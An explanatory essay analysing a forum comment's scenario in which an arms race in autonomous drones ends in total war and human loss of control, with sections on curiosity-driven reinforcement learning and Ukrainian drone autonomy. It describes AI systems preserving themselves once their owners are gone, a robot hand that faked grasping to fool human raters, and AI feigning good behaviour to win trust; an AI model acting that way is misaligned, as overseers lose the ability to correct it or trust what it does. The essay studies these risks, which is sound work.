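# How a war fought by autonomous machines could end human control without a misaligned superintelligence

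## The scenario and where it comes from

Most stories about artificial intelligence ending human control of the world depend on a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Chess programs already have that kind of lead over human players, and a superintelligence would also have it in engineering, persuasion and military strategy. In these stories, its makers usually train it badly, and it ends up with aims they didn't want and outmanoeuvres them.

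Another scenario involves no misaligned superintelligence. Rival states deploy more and more autonomous drones and robots because each expects to lose if it holds back. Eventually they use them in a total war, in which states commit all their resources and treat the enemy's whole society as a target, as in the Second World War. A large share of humanity dies. Some AI systems survive and try to keep the economy running themselves. If this sequence is plausible, weapons that did what their owners wanted could still lead to disaster in a world that had solved the problem of misaligned superintelligence.

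### The comment

The sequence in this form comes from a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long argued about AI risk. The commenter was replying to *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a 2024 dialogue by an author whom other readers in the thread call Zack. The comment starts from the observations that evolution favours AI over humans and that people are already successfully training curious AI systems to control robots.

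A curious agent is an AI system that earns reward in training for reaching new or unpredictable situations as well as for doing its task. A toddler who opens every cupboard in a strange kitchen learns in roughly this way. The commenter uses "evolution" to mean competitive selection rather than genetic change, in which owners copy and fund the systems that help them win and drop the others.

From there the commenter expects the ratio of humans to drones to become "highly lopsided", and then somebody uses the drones in a total war. The drones would be autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The war "greatly reduces human population and possibly drives humans to extinction". The commenter leaves open which of these happens. In a population collapse, a large share of humanity dies within years, but unlike in extinction, there are survivors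 who could rebuild.

The commenter is much less confident about what happens after the collapse, writing "at that point I'd stop making significant bets". They still expect that at least a few curious drones would be able to notice that they were themselves at risk of dying out with their "hosts" gone. These drones would then try to run the economy, probably by communicating with large language models, if any had survived, or through links to them that people had built before the war. The commenter does not predict whether the attempt would succeed. The comment also contains no dates or probabilities, so it is best read as a sketch of a mechanism.

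In the scenario, the drones that come to outnumber people are "sufficiently-controlled" ones. This means that until the war, their owners can direct them well enough to want more of them.

### What the dialogue was about

The dialogue's title plays on a joke among AI researchers, who picture a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, holding up a friendly mask. The two characters, the optimist Simplicia and the pessimist Doomimir, argue about imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour, as in the first stage of training a language model. They disagree about whether a system that has learned decent behaviour from human examples will still behave decently once it is powerful.

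Doomimir thinks not, because a machine that predicts what nice people would do need not be nice, just as an actress can play a drunk without being drunk. Simplicia answers that only behaviour matters for safety, and that training can determine behaviour quite exactly. As evidence, she cites a toy case in which researchers trained small networks on some of the sums in clock arithmetic (where 7 + 8 makes 3). The networks learned a real method, which involves arranging the numbers around a circle, and got sums right that they had never seen. Doomimir replies that good behaviour may only be a way to gain trust, as when a con man pays back five dollars so that he can get a bigger loan.

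They also argue about a video-game agent that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of each level, then kept running to the right after the coin had moved. Simplicia regards this as a fixable training error, since moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixes it. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that specific failure, as she would have to with a sufficiently powerful system. His question rests on his main claim that any system that does powerful thinking will search for plans that serve some goal, and that training by human approval will favour systems that try to please the judges. At the start of the sequel, *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia summarises his position as near-certainty that attempts to align AI within the current paradigm will fail.

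The drone commenter finds all this "overly complicated" as a case for concern. Doomimir's argument depends on a theory about the inner workings of machines that nobody has built yet, while the commenter's concern, which the commenter describes as milder, assumes only arms races and working robots.

The drone argument is also simpler because it holds even if Simplicia is right. Her optimism concerns language models, which learn mostly from human text and are only afterwards adjusted somewhat by reward. In the comments on the debate, Simplicia's side conceded that powerful general systems built by reinforcement learning alone (trial and error for reward) would make her very nervous. The example discussed was a robot hand that had learned from scratch, through human ratings, to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A curious drone controller is more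 like that hand than like a chatbot.

The selection argument also appears elsewhere in the thread. The user johnswentworth, who took over Doomimir's part, remarked that customers want systems that act, not just predict, and that this demand pushes developers towards riskier methods. He mentioned this only briefly, as a reminder. The drone commenter makes it the central argument and applies it to armies instead of customers.

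The commenter suggests that "perhaps concern can be averted" if "pure imitation-learned AIs like GPT4" could reliably contain the curious robots, but is "not at all convinced". The idea has weakened since. GPT-4 was never a pure imitator, because its makers also trained it on human approval. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, also finds that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. An AI trained only to imitate people would therefore lag behind the best systems, possibly including the robots it was meant to contain.

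### What the comment denies

The commenter writes, "None of that even needs a catastrophic superintelligence alignment failure". This means only that the scenario doesn't need a vastly superior machine with the wrong aims to cause the disaster. Some of the machines in it could still have the wrong aims.

In an earlier dialogue between the same characters, *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, Simplicia explains alignment as getting machines to behave in accordance with "human values and intent". In the drone scenario, machines can follow their operators' intent without serving human values. Intent alignment means that an AI system tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not that is good for humanity. A getaway driver who follows the robbers' directions exactly is a human example. Misaligned goals are aims an AI system pursues that its operator did not want it to have. A human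 parallel might be a call-centre worker whose pay depends on the number of calls closed and who starts hanging up on people.

A drone that bombs a city on its general's orders is intent-aligned, and the scenario can reach the collapse with only such drones. It also allows for many drones with somewhat misaligned goals, such as an unintended drive to explore. In the last step, machines act to preserve themselves after their owners have died. They may be carrying out the owners' standing orders, or they may be pursuing something the owners never wanted. Which of these counts as misalignment is disputed, and the answer affects how much of the outcome can be blamed on competition.

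### Losing control, passively and actively

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop AI systems and have no clear way to regain that power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. People can lose control by "passively ceding control", or AI systems can actively undermine control measures in pursuit of their own goals.

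In the passive case, people delegate work and then cannot take it back. TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* illustrates this with a chief executive who hands tasks to an AI system. Months pass without an error, so the executive checks less and delegates more, while firms that restrict their AI systems fall behind. In the end the executive's role is "largely nominal", although the AI system never resisted. Simplicia, the optimist, also worries that people will eventually lose the ability to correct course as civilisation delegates more of its thinking to machines. In the active case, the AI system resists losing control, like an employee who changes the locks on learning of their dismissal. Doomimir mostly fears this kind of loss.

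The drone scenario is almost entirely passive until the collapse. States hand the fighting over to drones step by step, for reasons that make sense at the time, and no drone has to disobey.

This makes it a poor fit for the most widely used definition of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues apply the term when at least one general-purpose AI system, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, runs "outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording and adds that even an irreversible loss need not mean extinction, since it could leave humanity alive but wholly marginal. On this definition, an army of drones under a functioning general staff is not out of control, however many people it kills. Even after the generals were dead, a swarm of specialised drones might not qualify,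 because the definition covers only general-purpose systems, though the surviving language models would. Bengio and colleagues also classify loss of control as a malfunction, and nothing has malfunctioned in the early part of the drone story.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give a broader account that fits better. They argue that writers on loss of control seldom define control, and they define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not already certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. On this account, power over other things is only a means to achieving one's goals. In their example, a farmer who cannot cook stays hungry despite a good harvest.

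On their account, whoever is in control needs four things, and the drone scenario threatens all of them:

- The ability to set goals and change them. Chin and colleagues list ceasing to exist among the ways to lose this, which is what extinction would amount to.
- A working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Commanders who cannot follow a battle between machines no longer have one.
- Enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the authors call requisite variety. A few people facing a very large number of drones would be short of it.
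- Enough agreement among the goals of the parts. They mean agreement between each part and the whole, and also between one part and another.

The last of these seems the most useful for this subject. Every drone could do exactly what its own general wanted while the generals tried to destroy each other, and humanity as a whole would then have lost control in this sense. Chin and colleagues accept consequences of this sort. They hold that control is relative to who has it and at what level, and that enough disruption can make people lose it without any AI system gaining it. They also think this can happen far below the level of superintelligence. Under such a broad definition, many ordinary wars would count as well, as they more or less concede when they write that the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. The scenario is therefore coherent under their definition, but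 that doesn't show that AI makes it more likely.

Nor does current evidence settle that. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, today's systems do use limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios, but the evidence concerns separate component abilities and does not establish that current systems could cause a full loss of control. In any case it bears mainly on active loss. A passive route through war has to be judged on other grounds, such as what armies buy and how wars escalate. (The drone war story that Critch and Tsimerman tell bears on escalation in particular.)

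### The links in order

The scenario requires every step to happen, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each given the earlier ones. Six steps at 80 per cent each give about 26 per cent, and six at 50 per cent give under 2 per cent. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, but they show why a series of plausible steps can still be unlikely as a whole. Humans could still lose control if one of the steps didn't happen, as the chief executive in the TIME example does without any fighting.

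The comment runs some of the steps together. Separated out, they are:

1. Developers succeed in building curious agents that can control robots and drones in the physical world, and curiosity turns out to be useful there.
2. Armies hand over more and more of the fighting to autonomous weapons, until machines greatly outnumber the people who could oversee them.
3. Competitive selection favours the more self-directed systems. States that would prefer to keep people in charge find that they can't afford to, and no other AI system reliably contains the drones.
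4. A war breaks out between such forces, becomes total, and nobody manages to stop it.
5. The war causes a population collapse, or extinction.
6. Some AI systems survive, still work, and try to run an economy without people. How long they last depends on industrial closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a production system can make without outside supply. A household that grows its own vegetables but buys its salt, jars and gas has rather little of it.

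## How curiosity is built into robots and drones

The first step in the scenario is for developers to build curious agents that can control physical machines. They have partly done this. Researchers have flown a drone whose training included a reward for exploring, but the drone had stopped learning before it took off, which matters a lot for the later steps.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action, usually with a neural network. The environment then returns a number called the reward. A drone's reward might go up when it gets closer to a target and down when it hits a wall. Training adjusts the network so that it becomes more likely to pick actions that lead to more reward over a whole run, not just at the next step.

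The method struggles when rewards are rare. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, note that in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps. Until it does, it has nothing to learn from. Developers therefore add a second reward, which the agent can earn anywhere:

total reward = task reward + β × novelty reward

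The number β sets how much novelty counts. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used a β of 0.01 on five Atari games with rare rewards, and scores improved in four. At that weight, a step with a novelty reward of 3 adds 0.03 to the total, so about 33 such steps are worth one task point. The study also used a nine-room maze with a single reward at the far end. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found it, while agents that also received the novelty reward typically learned to reach it every time.

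### Measuring novelty

The simplest novelty reward shrinks with each visit to a place. If it equals 1/√n on the nth visit, it is 1 the first time and 0.1 the hundredth time. Counting visits doesn't work well with camera images, because hardly any two are identical.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, use prediction error instead. A second network, the forward model, predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and the agent earns more when the prediction is worse. Predicting every pixel is a bad idea, since leaves moving in a breeze would produce errors forever without mattering to the agent. So another network first boils each image down to a list of numbers, called features. It learns which features to keep from a side task, which is to work out from the images before and after an action what the action was.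 Leaves don't help with that, so they mostly drop out. The reward is then

novelty reward = (η/2) × ‖φ̂ − φ‖²

where φ stands for the actual features of the next image, φ̂ for the predicted ones and η for a scaling constant. The double bars with the square mean that one adds up the squared differences. Suppose there are only two features (the real network had 288), the prediction is (0.2, 0.5) and the truth is (0.6, 0.2). The squared differences are 0.16 and 0.09, so with η = 1 the reward is 0.125. After many similar events the prediction might improve to (0.5, 0.2), and the reward falls to 0.005. The agent now has to go somewhere else to earn more. With no task reward at all, an agent trained this way crossed a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

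Random network distillation does without the forward model. The developer takes a network with random weights and never trains it. A second network, the predictor, learns to copy the first one's output on whatever images the agent comes across, and the reward is the copying error:

novelty reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Here x is the current image, f the fixed network and f̂ the predictor. In a new room, the fixed network might output (0.3, −0.7) and the predictor (0.1, 0.1), so the reward is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. After many visits, the predictor might output (0.3, −0.6), and the reward falls to 0.01. The method only requires the predictor to be accurate on familiar images and inaccurate on others, and the outputs themselves have no meaning.

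With this bonus, Burda and colleagues' agent averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without it and 4,753 for an average human player. But the agent rarely finished the first level, which requires saving two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier ones. Burda and colleagues concluded that the method could not handle coordinated decisions over long periods. This is a limit of one bonus in 2018, not of AI in general, but running an economy would consist largely of such decisions.

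A third measure, empowerment, rewards control over the future. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors later register:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) is the number of bits of information that the action A gives about the next state S′, and the maximum is taken over all ways of choosing actions in the current state s. As *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) explains, empowerment roughly measures how many different next states the agent can bring about. In an open field where four moves lead to four different squares, empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner where two of the four moves leave the agent where it was, only three next states are possible, so empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If every move leads to the same place, empowerment is zero.

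Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. It also depends on what the designer counts. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends the measure to groups and includes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state the agent should control. For a drone, these might be only its own position, or they might include objects around it. Empowerment is not quite curiosity, since a familiar place can score highly. It seems closer to what the last link of the scenario requires, though, because a machine that has lost its power supply has few options left. (Whether any of these drives counts as a misaligned goal is a separate question.)

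### The noisy television

Rewarding an agent for prediction error has a well-known flaw, because some things stay unpredictable however long the agent watches them. If a fair coin toss is recorded as 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 every time. An agent that has explored everything else can get more reward by watching coin tosses. The usual example is a television showing static.

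In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested the example by putting a television in the maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when run for long enough. The problem also occurs without a television. In their random network distillation experiments, Burda and colleagues compared their bonus with one based on forward prediction, using a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeats the player's last action at random. The forward-prediction agent averaged 400 points. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because near the doorway it could not predict which side the next step would end on.

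Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Reward the improvement in prediction instead of the error. Nothing improves with a coin, so the coin soon pays nothing. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, but it is expensive to compute.
- Leave out whatever the agent cannot affect, as the learned features of Pathak and colleagues do. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this fails once the agent holds the remote control, since its own actions then cause the noise.
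- Train several forward models and reward the variance between them, an approach that *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022) describes. On the coin they all settle at 0.5, so the variance is zero.
- Use features that come out nearly the same for neighbouring frames. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) argues that random images then average out and become easy to predict.

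Random network distillation partly remedies the problem of noise, because its fixed network always gives the same output for the same image. Other machines also create noise. *Wonder Wins Ways* (Pan, Liu and Wang, 2025) covers groups of agents that cannot communicate. Each agent uses a model of its peers' intentions to filter out spurious surprises. This method beat earlier ones on simulated benchmarks.

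A battlefield has many unpredictable sights, such as smoke, foliage and other machines, and an enemy could add more on purpose, for example with flickering decoys. But the decoys would mainly distract a drone that was still computing its curiosity reward in the field.

### Curiosity where mistakes are fatal

Most of these experiments let the agent start again after it dies. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) studied how danger affects exploration in a grid world with walls, ice on which moves have random results, and lava that ends the run. One agent was rewarded for information gain, which is how much it expected an observation to change its model of the world. It discovered the most states, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to learn its random dynamics and slid into the lava. An agent rewarded for empowerment stayed in its starting state and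 never died.

An agent rewarded with the sum of the two rewards did better than an agent given either one alone. It explored most of the map and avoided uncontrollable areas once it had identified them. The advantage was smaller for a more realistic agent that had to learn a model of the world from images. For an army, these results suggest that drones driven by curiosity alone would be lost in large numbers, and that a designer could trade exploration against losses by changing the weight of each reward. The evidence is weak because it comes from a grid world.

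The game experiments also produced behavior that resembles self-preservation. The purely curious agents in the large-scale study learned to avoid dying, though dying carried no penalty, because it sent them back to the start of the game, where everything was already predictable. A drone that has been shot down doesn't restart somewhere familiar, so this result is weak evidence that curiosity would lead drones to detect threats to their own survival, as the scenario's last step requires.

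A novelty reward can also draw an agent toward danger, so it does not consistently produce a tendency to survive. Once the random network distillation agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often started jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. The researchers suspect it did this because dangerous states are hard to reach, and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

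### From games to flying robots

In the large-scale study, curious agents with no task reward outscored a random player in about three quarters of the Atari games, though in some games they did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agents did well because game designers lay out levels so that new sights lead to progress. Wars aren't laid out this way, so success in games is poor evidence that curiosity helps in the field.

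The evidence from robots is thinner but more relevant. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning based Low-Level Flight Control* (2023) adapted prediction-error curiosity to low-level control of a flying robot. The clearest recent result comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation* (2026), in which Malczyk, Kulkarni and Alexis trained a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, to fly to a target while steering its camera. The drone earned reward for getting closer to the target and lost reward for jerky movements and for coming too near obstacles. One version also earned an exploration reward proportional to the number of small cubes of space that its sensors had just revealed for the first time.

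They then compared the versions with and without this reward in a simulated train station, with a target about 42.5 metres away. Over five runs, the share of the station that the drone discovered rose from about 47.5% without the reward to 61% with it, and both versions reached the target at similar rates. In simulated corridors with 30 obstacles, the share discovered rose from 43.4% to 63.4%, while the success rate fell from 95.4% to 94.3%. So the drone saw much more and still did its task almost as well. Five runs between the same two points in one building is a small test, but the corridor results were similar.

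The team also flew the exploring version on a real quadrotor, in a cluttered corridor 15 metres long and in a T-shaped one. It got through both, turning its camera towards unexplored areas. In the T-shaped corridor, a rival method with a fixed camera got stuck until the researchers removed two panels, and then hit an obstacle on its way to the target. These flights show that the controller works outside the simulator, but not how much the exploration reward contributed, because the rival also couldn't turn its camera. The obstacles stood still, nobody attacked the drone, and the controller's speed commands went up to only one metre per second.

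Other new work remains in simulation. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) trains simulated robot arms, one of them with a humanlike hand, to gather data about what their camera shows. Adding the prediction error of a world model to a purely visual curiosity reward made learning faster and more accurate. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), Kutscher, Keller and colleagues trained agents in a simulated fruit fly's body with 20 different internal rewards and no task. The agents rewarded for learning a set of clearly distinguishable skills matched the behaviour and brain activity of real flies best, ahead of those rewarded for prediction error. Machines described as "curious" can therefore behave quite differently from one another.

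### Frozen controllers and machines that keep learning

In the quadrotor study, curiosity existed only during training. The simulator calculated the exploration reward from a complete map of each environment, which the drone never received. There is no such map in a real corridor, so the drone could not have calculated the reward in flight even if it had been able to learn from it. Malczyk and colleagues list adapting the controller during flight as future work. Kutscher and colleagues likewise froze their fly controllers before testing them.

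A controller whose weights are frozen after training can still look curious. The quadrotor peers around corners because training rewarded it for doing so, and the Mario agent of Pathak and colleagues explored later levels faster because of habits it had learned in the first. But if the world changes in a way that training did not cover, a frozen controller will not teach itself a new skill, such as repairing a power line.

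The scenario needs something closer to a machine that keeps exploring and learning after deployment. Prediction error and random network distillation both use only what the agent observes, so a drone with enough computing power could calculate them on board. The bigger obstacle is the amount of experience required. Most of the random network distillation experiments used about 490 million steps. A single drone making ten decisions a second, as the quadrotor did, would need about 19 months of continuous flight to match that. Ten thousand drones pooling their data would need less than an hour and a half. Steps in an Atari game aren't really comparable to flying time, but the calculation shows how a large fleet could gather experience much faster.

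Even then, an army could more easily improve its fleet without any drone learning by itself. It could collect recordings from the front, retrain the controller at a base and send out new weights. The quadrotor's controller took about two hours to train in simulation on one graphics card. Retraining at a base seems more likely than learning on the drones, because commanders can test a new controller before they release it. It would also make the last step of the scenario less plausible, because after a collapse the improvement would stop unless the base and its computers had survived.

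A language model with frozen weights can still adapt by reading documents and keeping notes as it works through an unfamiliar problem, which may be why the commenter expects the surviving drones to turn to language models. In that scenario, most of the flexibility would come from the language models rather than the drones' curiosity.

Fielded military drones are probably a long way from machines that explore and learn by themselves, and may not use curiosity in training either. Any autonomy they now have in combat is mostly for navigating and for recognising or following targets, and developers can train target recognition on labelled images without a novelty reward. None of the robot experiments above involved a weapon. Because military programmes are secret, a manufacturer could use an exploration reward in a simulator without outsiders being able to tell. A drone that rewrote its own controller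 in the field would be a much bigger step, and would not appeal to an army that wants its weapons to behave predictably.

The first link is therefore partly in place. Developers can train and fly curious controllers, and the technique makes them measurably better at looking around, which is useful for reconnaissance. Developers don't yet have machines that stay curious after training, and it isn't obvious that armies would want them.

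### Could imitators contain them?

The commenter's one safeguard, containment by AIs trained only to imitate, is appealing because these AIs were not trained with rewards, which can push an AI towards strange ways of scoring points. They therefore seem less likely to have acquired goals that would make them unreliable guards.

But today's leading language models are even further from pure imitation than GPT-4 was. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia could still describe reinforcement as "the cherry on top" of a cake made of text prediction. *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* traces this use of reinforcement back to InstructGPT, a 2022 version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained by reinforcement from human feedback. Simplicia mentions that Anthropic had another language model do the grading, guided by a written list of principles.

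Reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of training language models. Developers now also give their models large numbers of problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to the successful ones. It can learn methods this way that no human example shows. A model trained heavily like this still knows a great deal from human text, but how it uses that knowledge depends partly on what earned reward.

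*TVWorld* (2026) describes a small system, an agent that operates a television's menus by remote control. Training it on example routes through the menus took about 27 hours of computing on a graphics processor, and the reinforcement training that followed took about 280, roughly ten times as much. This ratio covers only the final stages of training, because the agent started from an existing model that had already gone through its own much larger training. It also doesn't show the exact split in the leading models, which their developers mostly don't disclose.

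A government could still order a guard that is a pure imitator by stopping after the first stage. But people have left few records of supervising thousands of autonomous drones for it to imitate, and an imitator is least reliable where records are scarce. A machine that is still collecting a novelty reward tends to move towards unusual situations, where there are few such records. The guard would also need to keep up with controllers that choose an action ten times a second.

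Frozen controllers would be easier to guard because their weights haven't changed since testing, but ordinary testing and a reliable off switch might provide much of the protection they need without an imitator. A guard trained by reinforcement might be better at spotting trouble in machines that keep learning, but it would no longer be a pure imitator, so trust in it would have to be based on testing and monitoring.

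Each state would install guards on its own fleet and instruct them to keep the drones obedient. Up to the point of war, the scenario needs only obedient drones. A guard that worked perfectly might prevent a fleet from escaping human control afterwards, but it would not prevent the state from ordering an attack.

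## How far armies have handed fighting to machines

In Ukraine, drones already do most of the killing, but people still choose most of the targets. For the scenario's second step to happen, armies would have to hand over much more of the fighting, until machines greatly outnumber the people who could oversee them.

Drones cause roughly 70 to 80% of battlefield casualties in the war in Ukraine, as Kirichenko (2025) reported for the US Army War College. Ukraine built nearly 2 million of them in 2024. That year its forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about one for every 200 built, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The share with AI functions has probably risen since. By spring 2026 at least 200 Ukrainian companies were working on AI capabilities,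 according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

### Fewer soldiers, more machines

The ratio has shifted partly because Ukraine is short of soldiers. In *‘We don’t have infantry’*, Livingstone (2026) reported in February that Ukrainian front-line units often operated at 50 to 60% of their planned strength, and some at 30%. In some sectors, at most 12 soldiers held 5 to 10 kilometres of front. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, had said in January that about 200,000 troops were absent without leave, and analysts put the total shortfall at 300,000. In many places Ukraine now uses drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery in place of infantry.

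Ground robots are the newest of these machines. In April, Gatopoulos and Arhirova reported in *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* that, according to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the robots had supported more than 20,000 missions over three months of 2026, or about 220 a day. The total includes supply runs and medical evacuations as well as direct combat, so it doesn't show how often the robots fought. One of the missions was a successful attack without any human soldiers.

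Such attacks still depend on human operators. Ukraine carried out its first in December 2024 near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and small drones. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and the surviving robots drove back behind Ukrainian lines. CSIS points out that people steered all the machines remotely. At that time, Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to work on ground robots that could find their own way.

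Production figures can also make drone operators seem more outnumbered than they are. Kirichenko mentions a Ukrainian non-profit, OCHI, that collects video from more than 15,000 front-line drone crews. If those crews had split the 2 million drones of 2024 evenly, each would have received about 130, or one every two or three days. Many of these drones explode on their only flight, so at any moment Ukraine probably had more people operating drones than drones in the air. This estimate is rough, since the figures come from different sources and some drones fly many times. The ratio would change if one person could run a large group at once. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, pilots in 2025 struggled to handle more than five drones, while AI systems could potentially control hundreds.

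Russia has more resources than Ukraine and a more centralised industry, so it can quickly mass-produce whatever works. It has said less and less about its military AI since 2022. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that Russian operators still pick the target, which the drone then pursues. She thinks Russia is behind on data, because it has no equivalent yet of Delta, the Ukrainian system that combines battlefield information.

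The United States has mostly been reorganising. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to have an initial capability. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The plan is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants but weaker evidence of what it has, because it is meant to fix problems that have kept the American military from adopting cheap drones in large numbers.

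China affects the war in Ukraine mainly as a supplier. Ukrainian forces fly Chinese-made Mavic drones, and CSIS lists China's ban on selling Ukraine key drone and electronic parts among the pressures that shaped Ukraine's own industry. China and the United States are both spending billions on autonomous weapons, but neither is developing them in combat as Ukraine and Russia are. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of China's spending has produced working weapons.

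### One attack, step by step

The most common Ukrainian-built attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. To destroy a truck several kilometres away, the pilot or the software has to fly the drone there, search the area, recognise the truck, decide to attack and steer the drone into it.

Software can navigate a drone without a satellite signal by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the terrain. Ukrainian drones do this on short flights and on deep strikes into Russia. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian airfields and used them to damage many bombers. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian organisation that develops drone technology, told Euromaidan Press that the AI in that operation mainly stabilised the drones and kept them on course, and made no decisions about targets.

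Searching for targets is harder. A Ukrainian drone officer told Euromaidan Press in spring 2026 that AI-assisted drones regularly missed things human pilots could spot, although developers had plenty of footage of Russian tanks to train them on. By October, reports were more favourable. Martyshchenko, writing for Radio Svoboda, quoted a description of software that marks a target with a small square from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it at all. CSIS had already given an average range of one kilometre in combat and up to two in ideal conditions. The officer's account and the later reports could both be true, because a tank on open ground is much easier to find than one under trees.

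Next the software has to recognise what it has found. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, says its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. That is the manufacturer's own figure, and a program's certainty isn't the same as its accuracy. If 80% of its identifications were right, 200 in every thousand would be wrong, and some of those could be friendly vehicles. In 2025 a drone commander described software that mistook puddles with a metallic sheen for vehicles. After Spiderweb, Russia put tyres and fresh paint on its aircraft so that they would no longer match the images that drones carried.

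In principle, the decision to attack is the easiest step to automate. A programmer sets a threshold, and the drone attacks anything that scores above it. But every error in the earlier steps then turns into an attack. In most cases a person still decides. Stepanenko said in spring 2026 that automatic decision-making was "still missing" on both sides. There are probably exceptions by now. The headline of Martyshchenko's report translates as "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists said in November that drones able to strike independently had been in use in a few places, though not widely.

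Armies have gone furthest in automating a drone's final approach. The pilot marks a target, such as a truck, on the screen, and the drone follows it and dives, even if the radio link fails on the way. Both armies field attack drones and interceptors that can do this. CSIS found that with autonomous navigation, including this last stretch, the success rate rose from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It also found that one or two drones now often achieve what used to take eight or nine.

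These figures are less reliable than they look, because they come from interviews with officers and manufacturers, and landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target could count as a success. Kirichenko also puts the final success rate for FPV drones at around 80%, but the starting rate at 30 to 50%, which would make the gain much smaller. Pilots who tried AI targeting in 2025 complained that it couldn't reliably follow moving vehicles.

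### Trials and mass use

Most of the parts of an autonomous weapon are therefore in use, but hardly any drones combine all of them. Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts that weapons which navigate, detect, select and strike on their own didn't exist yet. One of the developers, known as Walrus, told the outlet that both sides already had the capability but didn't use it widely. The disagreement seems to be about what counts as existing, since a drone can do all of this in a test and still not be reliable enough for an army to trust ten thousand of them near its own troops.

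AI-guided drones first moved from trials to large-scale use in Ukraine in March 2024, according to Viktor Sakharchuk of the drone company Twist Robotics. A supplier then sold cheap kits without training, the kits performed badly, and by June soldiers had lost interest.

Cooperation between drones is at a similar stage. By mid-2025 Ukrainian forces had flown over a hundred missions with software from the company Swarmer, which lets a group of drones work out which one strikes first and adapt if that one fails. CSIS still described swarming as small-scale experiments in which the drones do not yet fully communicate, decide and adapt together.

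Cost is another obstacle. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, Ukraine's state defence-technology accelerator, put the price of a simple AI targeting system at about $150 per drone in 2025. Shipovich put it at about $25. More capable software needs a better camera and a more powerful processor, which add weight and drain the battery. Pilots often find it more practical to buy another drone.

None of these systems is a curious agent. Ukrainian developers train small models on small sets of images and send out new versions when the enemy changes its camouflage. This is retraining at a base, which seemed the likelier route for armies, and it means the drones don't need to explore.

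### Jamming and the shortage of pilots

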